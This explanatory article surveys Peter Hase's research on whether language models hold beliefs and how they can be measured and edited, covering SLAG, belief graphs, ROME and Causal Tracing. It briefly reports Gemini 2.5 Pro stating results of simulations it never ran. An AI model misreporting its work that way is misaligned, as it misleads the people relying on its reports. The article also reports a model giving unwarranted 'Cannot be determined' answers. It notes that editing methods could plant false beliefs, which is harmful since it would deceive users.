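# Peter Hase's research on detecting, editing and evaluating the beliefs of language models

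## Peter Hase's question and what counts as a belief in a language model

Peter Hase is an AI researcher who studies whether language models have beliefs, how a developer can change a single belief, and how to tell whether the change worked. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. When asked which country Paris is in, it answers France. Hase wants to know whether the model believes this in any meaningful sense, and whether someone could change that one belief, so that the model places Paris in Italy, without disrupting the rest of what it has learned.

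Hase did a PhD at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) under Mohit Bansal, spending summers at Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and then began a residency at the AI company Anthropic in 2024 (*About Me*). In July 2025, Hase announced a move to Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research, and to Stanford (Hase, 2025). Hase is now a Senior Science Associate at Schmidt Sciences and a Visiting Research Scientist at Stanford, according to the Schmidt Sciences staff page *Peter Hase*.

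### What there is to edit

Keeling and Street (2024) explain how language models work in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Paris is located in", a good model assigns most of the probability to "France". To generate text, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

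A language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information to the lists, and researchers call this running representation of the text the residual stream. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's representation separately. Researchers often describe the MLP as a store of facts.

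Each step's effect depends on the model's weights, which are the adjustable numbers in the network. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of internet text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it answer questions helpfully.

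A language model's weights contain no entry for Paris that a developer could look up and overwrite. Researchers therefore write the fact down outside the model as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), such as (Paris, is located in, France). In model editing, they look for a change to the model, usually to its weights, that makes it give a new object for the same subject and relation. Getting the new answer is only part of the aim, and the easier part to specify. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) sets out the full aim with the example of a model that wrongly denies that a viper is a vertebrate.

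| Statement | Relation to the edited fact | What a good edit does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A viper is a vertebrate. | The fact itself | Changes the answer to "true" |
| Vipers are vertebrates. | Paraphrase | Changes the answer in the same way |
| A viper has a brain. | Entailed fact | Makes the answer "true" as well |
| A viper is venomous. | Similar, but logically independent | Leaves the answer alone |
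| Chile is a country. | Unrelated | Leaves the answer alone |

Hase wants such a tool for safety reasons. His *Research Statement*, written at Anthropic, opens with a 2022 survey in which 36% of experts in natural language processing agreed that AI decisions could cause a nuclear-level catastrophe this century. Hase argues that developers cannot test a model on every input it will receive, and that they will need to keep adjusting specific knowledge and beliefs in a pretrained model. He hopes for models that report their beliefs and reasoning faithfully in ordinary language, so that people can check the reports and correct individual failures. One application he has in mind is removing knowledge that would help someone build a bioweapon.

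### Belief as information that comes in degrees

Saying that a language model has beliefs needs some defense, and Hase has used two. In 2021 he and his colleagues borrowed one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had asked whether raccoons have beliefs. Dennett wrote in 1995 that we can call the raccoon's internal state a "registration" or a "data-structure" instead, but we will still reason from that state to what the animal does next as we ordinarily reason about beliefs. On this view, a belief is only an informational state, separate from any motivational state, and even a thermostat has some. Hase and his colleagues used the word in the same "maximally bland (but maximally useful!)" sense.

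Attributing beliefs is useful because it helps us predict behavior. If someone puts eggs in a basket and leaves the room, and a second person moves the eggs to a bucket, we expect the first person to come back and look in the basket, because we assume they want the eggs and believe the eggs are still there. Dennett called this way of explaining behavior the intentional stance, and he saw no reason not to apply it to animals or robots where it works.

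A standard that a thermostat can meet is low, so Hase and colleagues added properties from the philosophers Newen and Starzak. Beliefs should combine with desires and other beliefs, and they should be at least minimally organized. Whoever holds them should respond to new information, sort new beliefs as they form, and show some logical consistency. These properties come in degrees, and Hase and colleagues argued against requiring a high degree of any of them, since a strict test would also exclude much of what people earnestly assert in everyday life.

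Hase and his coauthors wrote "belief" where earlier papers on editing wrote "knowledge" because philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. A model may contain a great deal of knowledge for its users, but justified true belief is harder to attribute to the model itself. Editors also often want to change what a model has wrong, and errors don't count as knowledge under that definition.

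### Belief as a state that aims at truth

By 2024 Hase had co-written a paper with a stricter standard for belief, *Are Language Models Rational?*. The UNC philosopher Thomas Hofweber led the work, and Elias Stengel-Eskin and Bansal were the other co-authors. Hase went through its argument that August on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in the episode *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. The argument begins with the observation that something can carry information without believing anything. A wolf's tracks in snow carry information about the wolf, which a person can read, but the snow has no beliefs. A dictionary may hold plenty of information about Paris without knowing anything about the city. According to Hofweber and his co-authors, tracks differ from beliefs because they have no standard of correctness to meet. A belief is supposed to be true, and a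 false one has failed as a belief.

In a model that has only been pretrained, the function of internal states is to help predict the training text, and text from the internet is full of falsehoods and contradictions. A state serves this function well if it leads the model to continue an essay of false claims with more claims of the same kind. The standard of correctness for these states is fidelity to the data rather than truth, so pretrained models generally do not have beliefs, however much information they store.

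Later training can supply the missing aim. Developers fine-tune models for truthfulness, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the training favors those they prefer. Developers might also select the training text for its truth, or connect the model to the world through a camera. Hofweber and his co-authors insist that the purpose matters, so text that merely happens to be true would not be enough. They also concede that human raters tie a model to what the raters believe, which may not amount to tying it to the truth, and they leave open how close the tie to the truth must be.

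The emphasis on purpose has an odd consequence. Two developers could train models on the same text and end up with identical weights, though one chose the text because it was true and the other chose it by luck. It seems to follow that one model could have beliefs and the other none, even though they would behave identically. That may be acceptable in a theory of what belief is, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to use beliefs to explain behavior.

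The stricter account has the advantage of distinguishing irrational models from arational ones. Rationality requires, among other things, that a set of beliefs be coherent, meaning that it agrees with logic and the laws of probability. A model trained to aim at truth is irrational if it affirms both a statement and its negation, because it breaks a norm that applies to it. The norm does not apply to a model that has only been pretrained, so the same contradiction makes that model arational, and may be a faithful copy of contradictory text. Most chatbots have had both kinds of training, so when one contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it is being irrational or arational. Hofweber and his co-authors proposed separating the two by pretraining a model on text whose coherence the experimenter controls, and Hase's group pretrained a model on such text the same year in its work on Bayesian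 belief revision.

### Reading a credence from a yes-or-no question

Probabilistic coherence concerns credences, which are strengths of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A credence applies to a whole proposition, but language models assign probabilities to tokens. Hofweber and his co-authors connect token probabilities to credences with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection.

Their first attempt is to ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and take the probability of "yes" as the next token. This comes out too low, because the model may also assent with "yeah" or "indeed". So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, and call the sum as(p). That is still too low, since some of the probability goes to evasions, such as a reply that an AI cannot discuss the matter. They therefore also add up all the ways of dissenting, as ds(p), and take a ratio:

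cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to forms of assent, 0.20 to forms of dissent and 0.20 to everything else, its credence in p is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. In practice, an experimenter can approximate this using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

This definition allows a model to be incoherent. A model could have a credence of 0.6 in both a statement and its negation, though the laws of probability require the two credences to sum to 1. This is a defect in a model meant to have accurate beliefs, and a 1998 argument by the philosopher James Joyce explains why. One can score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so that lower is better. The incoherent pair scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever statement is true, while a pair of 0.5 and 0.5 always scores 0.50. Joyce showed that for every set of credences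 that violates the laws of probability, some set that obeys them scores better whichever statements are true.

The measure depends on large assumptions, which Hase listed on AXRP: that models represent things in the world, that the model understands the question, and that it is trying to answer honestly. The host, Daniel Filan, described a model that privately believes Paris is the capital of Italy but says France to avoid a fuss. The Minimal Assent Connection would wrongly attribute to this model the belief that Paris is the capital of France. Hofweber and his co-authors accept this limit and claim to measure only revealed belief, meaning belief that shows in a model's answers.

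Keeling and Street, who work at Google, rejected the same formula, which they call the "Normalised Bridge Principle", for reasons that apply even to an honest model. They argue that "yes" and "no" count as evidence because of what they mean, but that "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the proposition, and the formula ignores them. There is no obvious way to include these words. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no rule for combining the two into one number. They also object that models give different probabilities for questions that mean the same thing, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed ...", so any formula tied to one phrasing privileges it arbitrarily.

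Hofweber and his co-authors deliberately leave hedged answers out of their definition of credence. They see whether a model's "I am quite sure" matches its credence as a separate question about its coherence, and they don't want the definition to settle it in advance. That reason is fair, but the definition can still give a misleading number. A model that puts 90% on "probably", 9.9% on "yes" and 0.1% on "no" gets a credence of 0.99, though few people would call it nearly certain.

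The problem of wording looks less serious than it did in 2024, at least for strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden quantity that any single answer reflects only noisily. In each of three settings, they asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases. The settings involved deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a given player is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and which way a social science experiment came out. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers, they inferred one number between 0 and 1 for each case and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the held-back answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models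 were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

So an observer need not pick one privileged phrasing, provided the model is good enough and the question has a yes-or-no answer. Keeling and Street's deeper doubt was whether models have credences at all, which they take to be psychologically real states that help cause behavior. They judged the evidence inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder set that issue aside. Their result is what one would hope for on Dennett's view of belief, but it does not settle whether the hidden quantity aims at truth.

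### Whether the aim at truth matters in practice

Filan pressed this point on AXRP, asking why it matters whether beliefs aim at truth if we can predict a model by treating its beliefs as whatever combines with desires to produce behavior. Hase granted that the two accounts can differ, since people want their beliefs to be true but parts of the mind still distort them to serve some goal. He defended the stricter account on practical grounds. An observer can ask a truthful system what it believes, then watch what it pursues, and so work out its beliefs and desires separately. This becomes less reliable when desires influence beliefs.

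Filan offered a stronger version. Behavior alone often doesn't determine what an agent believes, because different combinations of beliefs and desires can predict exactly the same actions. Requiring the beliefs to be mostly accurate narrows the possibilities. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also make accuracy a working requirement, partly because truth is much easier to test for than reasonableness. Hase liked the idea and suggested an experiment that would hold a model's desires fixed, give it more and more evidence, and test whether its behavior changes as a truth-seeker's would. He said the obstacle is that nobody yet knows what language models treat as evidence.

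Hase cares about getting the concept of belief right because he sees two risks. Researchers who study only a model's internal mechanisms may never reach a description general enough to keep pace with what models can do. Those who speak freely of beliefs and desires may forget how alien the systems are. Models still gave explanations of their own reasoning that did not match how they had reached the answer, and a model that contradicts itself may be imitating several speakers. A single "yes" to a question about Paris is weak evidence of belief. Hase said that to find out whether a person really believes something, you ask again in other words and then ask about the obvious consequences, to see whether they stand by their answer.

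## 2021: testing a model's beliefs and changing them

Hase and colleagues turned this way of questioning people into tests for language models in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021). The paper also presented a method for changing a model's answers and a way to map how the answers depend on one another. Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023) published a revised version at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, as *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*. The figures below come from the 2023 version. They match those of 2021 except for one label, which affects how to read the results on repeated edits.

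### Asking the same thing twice

Both models were small even for 2021, with about 100 million parameters (weights). RoBERTa-base judged statements true or false, and BART-base wrote short answers to questions. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned five copies for each dataset, starting from different random seeds, and averaged the results.

Their first test measured consistency under paraphrase, the share of pairs of equivalent questions that get the same answer. In zsRE, a set of about 150,000 questions based on Wikipedia, one such pair is "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" The model's answers agreed 69.5% of the time. On data from Wikidata5m, a database of more than 20 million fact triples, they agreed only 25.8% of the time. The Wikidata5m figure may slightly understate the model's consistency. One item asks for an award that the chemist Mary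 Good received. She received several, so a model could name a different correct award each time and still count as inconsistent.

On zsRE, the model gave the same answer to paraphrases of a question 91.8% of the time when its original answer was correct, but 61.4% of the time when it was wrong. Many of the wrong answers were therefore probably guesses rather than settled false beliefs.

The other two tests measure logical consistency, using pairs of statements from the LeapOfThought dataset in which the first implies the second. For example, if a viper is a vertebrate, then it has a brain. Consistency under entailment is the share of cases in which a model that correctly accepts the first statement also gets the second one right. The contrapositive test checks whether a model that gets the second statement wrong also rejects the first, since if a viper has no brain, it is not a vertebrate.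 Hase and colleagues did not test whether a model that denies that vipers are vertebrates also denies that they have brains, because the second denial doesn't follow from the first.

The model scored 85.6% on entailment and 16.5% on the contrapositive. Although a rule and its contrapositive are logically equivalent, the two scores are calculated differently, which accounts for most of the gap. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs like the one about vipers. It accepts the first statement in 940 of them and gets the consequence wrong in 135 of those, so its entailment score is 805 out of 940, or 86%. Suppose it also gets the consequence wrong in 27 of the 60 pairs where it rejects the first statement. That makes 162 pairs with a wrong consequence, and the model rejected the first statement in 27 of them, so its contrapositive score is 27 out of 162, or 17%. The same 135 failures lower both scores,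 but they are a much larger share of 162 than of 940. The 2021 appendix gives a related explanation, that the model tends to answer "true" and so seldom rejects the first statement.

Hase and colleagues concluded that models of this size had "limited belief-like qualities". The paraphrase results support that better than the contrapositive score does.

### Six measures of an edit

To judge a change to a belief, Hase and colleagues took four measures from earlier work on model editing and added two.

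| Measure | What it records | New in 2021? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Update success, main input | How often the edited model gives the desired answer | No |
| Update success, paraphrases | How often it gives the new answer to rewordings too | No |
| Update success, entailed data | How often it is right about facts that follow from the new answer | Yes |
| Retain rate, local neutral data | How many answers stay the same on similar but logically independent facts | Yes |
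| Retain rate, all data | How many answers stay the same on randomly chosen facts | No |
| Change in accuracy, all data | How much accuracy rises or falls on randomly chosen facts | No |

Without the entailed facts, an edit could score perfectly even if the model's outputs affirmed that a viper is a vertebrate but still denied that it has a brain. The local neutral facts test for the opposite fault, an edit that also changes answers it should leave alone. Correcting which award Mary Good received, for example, should not change the answer about where she studied, and a random question about someone else would be unlikely to reveal that error. According to the 2023 version, the 2022 paper on ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one weight matrix, reported neither measure.

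Hase and colleagues also made the task harder. Earlier studies had mostly replaced a model's answer with another of the model's likely answers, whether or not it was true. A method meant to fix mistakes should have to install the correct answer, to which the model may assign a very low probability. On zsRE, the same kind of editor succeeded 97.4% of the time with a likely alternative and 94.5% of the time with the correct answer. The difference is only about three points, but it means earlier work had overstated how well its methods would correct a model's mistakes.

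### Training a network to make the edit

The obvious way to change one answer is to fine-tune the model on that answer alone. The gradient gives the direction and relative size of the change to each weight that would most quickly make the desired answer more likely. An ordinary optimizer, such as SGD (stochastic gradient descent) or AdamW, then uses the gradient to update the weights over a few steps. Because the gradient is computed from only one fact, it doesn't account for what else these steps will change.

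A learned optimizer is a second network that corrects the gradient before anyone applies it. Hase and colleagues started from one called KnowledgeEditor, which Nicola De Cao, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov had published earlier in 2021. It encodes the question, the current answer and the desired answer as a single list of numbers. From this it builds matrices that rescale the gradient entry by entry, along with a factor that sets the overall size of the change. The new weights are

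θ* = θ + g(x, ŷ, y*, θ)

where θ stands for the old weights, g for the learned optimizer, x for the question, ŷ for the current answer and y* for the desired one. The matrices have to be of a simple kind that a few short lists of numbers can generate. For a layer 768 units wide, as in RoBERTa-base, the gradient has about 590,000 entries, and a network free to combine them in any way would need some 350 billion weights of its own.

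Someone using the finished optimizer supplies only the question and the desired answer. The other kinds of fact come in during training, through a loss, which is a number that training tries to make small. The full loss for SLAG (Sequential, Local and Generalizing updates) has five terms:

L = λ₁ · E(main input) + λ₂ · E(paraphrases) + λ₃ · E(entailed facts) + λ₄ · D(local neutral facts) + λ₅ · D(random facts)

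E is the cross-entropy, which is large when the edited model gives the right answer a low probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the edited model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. Each term is an average over the facts of that kind, and the λs set the terms' weights. The first three terms favor edits that make the model adopt the new answer and its consequences, and the last two penalize changes to its other predictions.

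No dataset had all five kinds of fact, and Hase and colleagues kept a term only if it improved results in tuning. In their talk slides, they report that the paraphrase term helped on Wikidata5m but not on zsRE, and that the local neutral term helped on Wikidata5m. They also report that the entailment term, which was meant to teach logical consequences, did not help on LeapOfThought, the only dataset that could test it.

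The "sequential" part of SLAG deals with a model that needs more than one correction. KnowledgeEditor learned from single edits, always starting with the original weights. SLAG can instead train on r edits in a row, where each edit starts from the weights the last one left behind, and adds up the losses:

L(sequence) = L(edit 1) + L(edit 2) + … + L(edit r)

To limit memory use, training treats the weights left by earlier edits as fixed when optimizing the current edit.

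### One edit and ten

The table compares SLAG with the best ordinary optimizer for each dataset, which was AdamW on FEVER, a collection of true and false claims, and SGD on the others. Success is measured on the main input, and the change in accuracy is measured on other data, in percentage points. For the ten-edit results, SLAG was trained on sequences of ten edits.

| Dataset | Method | Success, one edit | Accuracy change, one edit | Success, ten edits | Accuracy change, ten edits |
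| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER (true/false) | Ordinary | 100% | +0.2 | 92.8% | +1.2 |
| | SLAG | 99.99% | −0.2 | 91.3% | −12.0 |
| LeapOfThought (true/false) | Ordinary | 100% | +1.2 | 100% | −4.9 |
| | SLAG | 100% | −1.3 | 100% | −13.0 |
| zsRE (questions) | Ordinary | 99.4% | −0.4 | 82.7% | −2.4 |
| | SLAG | 94.3% | −0.3 | 87.6% | −1.7 |
| Wikidata5m (triples) | Ordinary | 98.1% | −2.0 | 56.8% | −4.0 |
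| | SLAG | 87.6% | −1.7 | 58.3% | −3.6 |

For a single edit, the ordinary optimizers did better than SLAG on most measures once Hase and colleagues had tuned them carefully. SLAG did better on a few measures, including two on Wikidata5m, where it carried the new answer over to paraphrases 80.7% of the time, against 68.8% for SGD, and left 47.9% of local neutral answers unchanged, against 41.5%. Both methods did poorly on the second of these, since correcting one fact about a person changed more than half of the model's answers to independent questions about the same person.

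Edits also made the model more consistent about the facts it had got wrong. After a SLAG edit, agreement between paraphrases rose from 61.4% to 94.5% on zsRE and from 24.7% to 84.6% on Wikidata5m, and accuracy on entailed facts rose from 58.3% to 75.5%. If many of the wrong answers were guesses, the edit may have given the model a stable answer where it had none.

Ten edits in a row were much harder. On zsRE, an optimizer without sequential training had a success rate of 0.1% and preserved only 0.05% of the model's other answers, so it had practically destroyed the model. The 2021 version of the paper calls this optimizer SLAG trained on single edits, while the 2023 version calls it KnowledgeEditor. If the 2021 label is right, sequential training alone raised the success rate to 87.6%. If the 2023 label is right, SLAG's other changes may also have contributed, such as training on correct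 answers and taking the same number of small steps in training as in use.

SLAG beat SGD by about five points on zsRE, but as a learned optimizer, it needs a large training set before it can make its first edit. On true/false data, the ordinary optimizers did better because they did less damage to the model's other beliefs. Neither approach protected nearby facts. After ten edits on Wikidata5m, the model kept 7.4% of its local neutral answers with SLAG and 6.4% with SGD.

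Ten edits is a short run by current standards. *HiEdit* (2026) tests its method on 8,000 edits, made one at a time, with facts from zsRE and a similar dataset called CounterFact. The method in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) stays stable up to 10,000 edits on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, though older methods often degrade as edits accumulate. Researchers have made less progress on what to measure. *HiEdit* measures whether an edit works, generalizes, and leaves unrelated facts and earlier edits intact, but it has no separate score for entailed facts.

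### Drawing the connections between beliefs

Hase and colleagues also used editing to see which of a model's beliefs depend on which others. They used the AdamW optimizer to reverse the model's answer to one of the 10,444 claims in the FEVER test set, then checked its answers to all the others. They drew an arrow from the edited claim to each claim whose answer had changed, then restored the model and repeated the process for the next claim. The resulting belief graph has a node for each claim and 1.88 million arrows.

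They found no clear reason why one claim was linked to another. The part of the graph they printed includes claims that Middle-earth is a real place, that the singer Bessie Smith died on a certain date, and that the Chrysler Building was always the world's shortest building. The 2023 version calls this a negative result about how a model organizes its beliefs.

The graph as a whole is less random. Every claim had at least one arrow. Editing any one of the most influential 5% of claims changed more than 390 other answers, and the 2023 version describes such claims as "core" beliefs. The most sensitive 5% of claims each changed in response to more than 1,088 different edits. Hase and colleagues also measured update-transitivity, which is how often changing A changes C, given that changing A changes B and changing B changes C. The rate was 66.6% on FEVER and 24.4% on LeapOfThought, while they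 expected 100% from a logically consistent model.

If the FEVER arrows had been placed at random, the figure would have been about 2%, so 66.6% does reflect some structure, though not necessarily a logical one. A few hundred claims on which the model is almost undecided could raise the figure on their own, because nearly any edit would flip them. The graph also depends on the editing method. AdamW changes weights throughout the network, and a more precise editor might not have produced many of these arrows.

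Hase and colleagues worried that a better editor could be used to plant false beliefs as well as correct them, and they did not know whether anyone could build one that only corrected them. They were also unsure how much a planted belief would affect a model's general behavior, and thought the effects might be far-reaching in a capable model.

### What tests on recent models find

Later work has addressed two limitations described in the 2023 version. Larger models might be more consistent than those tested, and the tests ignored degrees of belief, since a belief counted as changed only when the model's top answer changed.

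Smolin and Wilder infer a single hidden degree of belief from a model's answers to many questions. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Several of their 16 questions put the same choice in different terms. In one version, the model is told to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33%. In another, missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. In a third, the model is offered a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. In all three versions, anyone who simply maximizes the expected result would screen, or take the bet, once the probability reaches one in three.

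The strongest model came closest to switching at the stated probability in all three versions. Weaker models shifted with the wording and often bet only at a higher probability. For capable models, the hidden number explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers being predicted. For the best models, it still explained roughly 60 to 80% when the kind of wording, the subject matter or both were new to the statistical model making the predictions. Asking a top model directly for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance. This is a large change from BART-base, which often gave a different answer when the wording changed.

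Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief about a case can depend on how it starts reasoning. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 begin reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject five separate times, then sampled five probabilities from each beginning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the beginnings. For hard cases like these, some of the belief seems to form during the conversation, and editing only the weights would give less control over that part.

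None of this tests whether a model accepts the consequences of its beliefs. The closest recent counterpart to the 2021 logic tests is Gu and Chen's *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 350 questions, reworded each in four ways, and tested five models in April 2026, two of the models at two levels of reasoning. The models answered both the original and a contrapositive version correctly between 72.4% (GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning) and 98.6% (o4-mini) of the time. For a simple rewording, such as a switch to the passive voice, the range was 94.0% to 99.7%. These scores are not directly comparable with the 16.5% from 2021, which counted only cases where the model had already made a mistake. Many of the 2026 questions also state their premises, so they test reasoning more than stored belief.

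Gu and Chen's strictest measure counts a question as failed if the model makes an error on any of its five versions. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning scored 60.3% on this measure, although it answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly. With more reasoning, its score rose to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with or without the added reasoning. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 with stacked negations, but on questions about "all" and "some" the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and was wrong every time. Most of that inconsistency came from unwarranted caution, and few of the answers were outright contradictions.

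In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretrained models are consistent across negations, mutually exclusive statements and paraphrases. The models did poorly, and on some of the tests larger models did systematically worse than smaller ones. This fits the view that pretraining optimizes models for fidelity to text, and suggests that much of the consistency of today's chatbots comes from later training.

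Whether a model agrees with itself also depends on whether it can see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for sets of answers that break the laws of probability. If a model gives 0.6 to one of two exclusive outcomes and 0.5 to the other, a bookmaker could sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10 and never pay out more than 1. When the questions came in separate chats, more than half of the sets were exploitable in this way for almost every model and rule. Within one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Hase's 2021 tests put each question separately, so the results from separate chats are the fairer comparison, though exact agreement is a strict standard for answers that can vary from one run to the next.

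Filbry and colleagues tested how well models revise their probabilities when they get new evidence in a conversation, with their weights unchanged. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein, told the models how likely each class was and how each experiment worked, and gave them the results one by one. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, their probabilities were nearly exact. In a harder version that needed a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run. When the researchers let it run code, it matched the ideal reasoner.

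## 2023: where a fact is stored and where it can be changed or deleted

SLAG used a second network to work out how to change a model's weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) instead looked for the layer where the model stores a fact, then edited that layer. They used Causal Tracing to find the fact and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to rewrite it. Causal Tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers, and ROME's edits to those layers worked, so the two results seemed to support each other. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact helps in choosing which layer to edit, and found that it hardly helps.

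### Tracing a fact to a layer

Causal Tracing damages the model's input so that the right answer disappears, then repairs parts of the computation to see which repairs bring it back. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The experimenter runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as written and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter saves the representation of every token at every layer.
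2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that stand for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites the representation of one token at one layer with the saved copy, and the model computes the remaining layers from there. If "Seattle" becomes much more likely, that representation carried information about the fact.

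In practice, experimenters restore several adjacent layers together. Hase and colleagues usually restored five, and expressed the result as a fraction of the lost probability:

tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(corrupted)) / (p(clean) − p(corrupted))

If restoring some layers raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.47 (a made-up figure), the effect would be (0.47 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.51. Restoring those layers would have recovered about half of the probability lost to the noise.

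Meng and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 statements in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. They found a strong effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which in this example is the end of "Needle". Restoring MLP outputs there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

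### Writing a new fact into one layer

ROME treats one weight matrix in an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. The key is a list of numbers that represents the subject. Multiplying the matrix by the key gives the value, another list of numbers, which represents what the model recalls about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on short random texts that end with "Space Needle" and averages the layer's internal numbers at the last token. The average is the key, k*.
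2. It searches for a value, v*, that would lead the model to answer "Paris" if the layer produced it. The search penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark does not turn into something else.
3. It changes the matrix W so that k* produces v*.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the matrix now returns exactly the new value. Many other changes to W would do the same, but this one disturbs the values of the other keys least. The change is "rank one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

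Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts to install. After edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the new answer was more likely than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% of cases when they reworded the prompt. They also tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, and it worked best in roughly the places where tracing effects were strong. But they compared averages over many facts, which could match even if tracing didn't help predict where to edit any particular fact.

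### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase and colleagues made the comparison for 652 individual facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. Many had their strongest tracing effects at layers 1–3 or 16–20 of the model's 28. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads a change over several layers, succeed by editing layers 4–9.

For each fact, the researchers applied ROME separately at nine layers and recorded the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

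rewrite score = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before))

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.97 scores about 0.97, because it achieves 0.95 of a possible 0.98 increase. If tracing a fact could identify where to edit it, edits should score higher where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between edit score and tracing effect was weakly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero.

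Hase and colleagues also measured how well the edited layer and the tracing effect predict the rewrite score, using R², the share of the variation in scores that a statistical model accounts for. When the only predictor was the layer ROME had edited, R² was 0.947. Adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.948. The tracing effect alone gave an R² of 0.016.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 0.947 probably reflects the gap between the last layer and the rest. That left little variation for tracing to explain. When the measure was ROME's success on paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

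Tracing might still help with tasks other than installing a false answer, so Hase and colleagues tried four variants that resemble Causal Tracing more closely in their input, target or objective. The table uses their prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". They applied ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning to each variant. The last column gives the most that tracing added for any of these methods, beyond what the choice of layer explained.

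| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Explained variation added by tracing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error Injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model's answer to the noised prompt more likely | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noised | 3.2 points |

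The result for Fact Erasure is perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help with erasing it. Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it has the same noised input and target as Causal Tracing. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using Causal Tracing to choose the layer.

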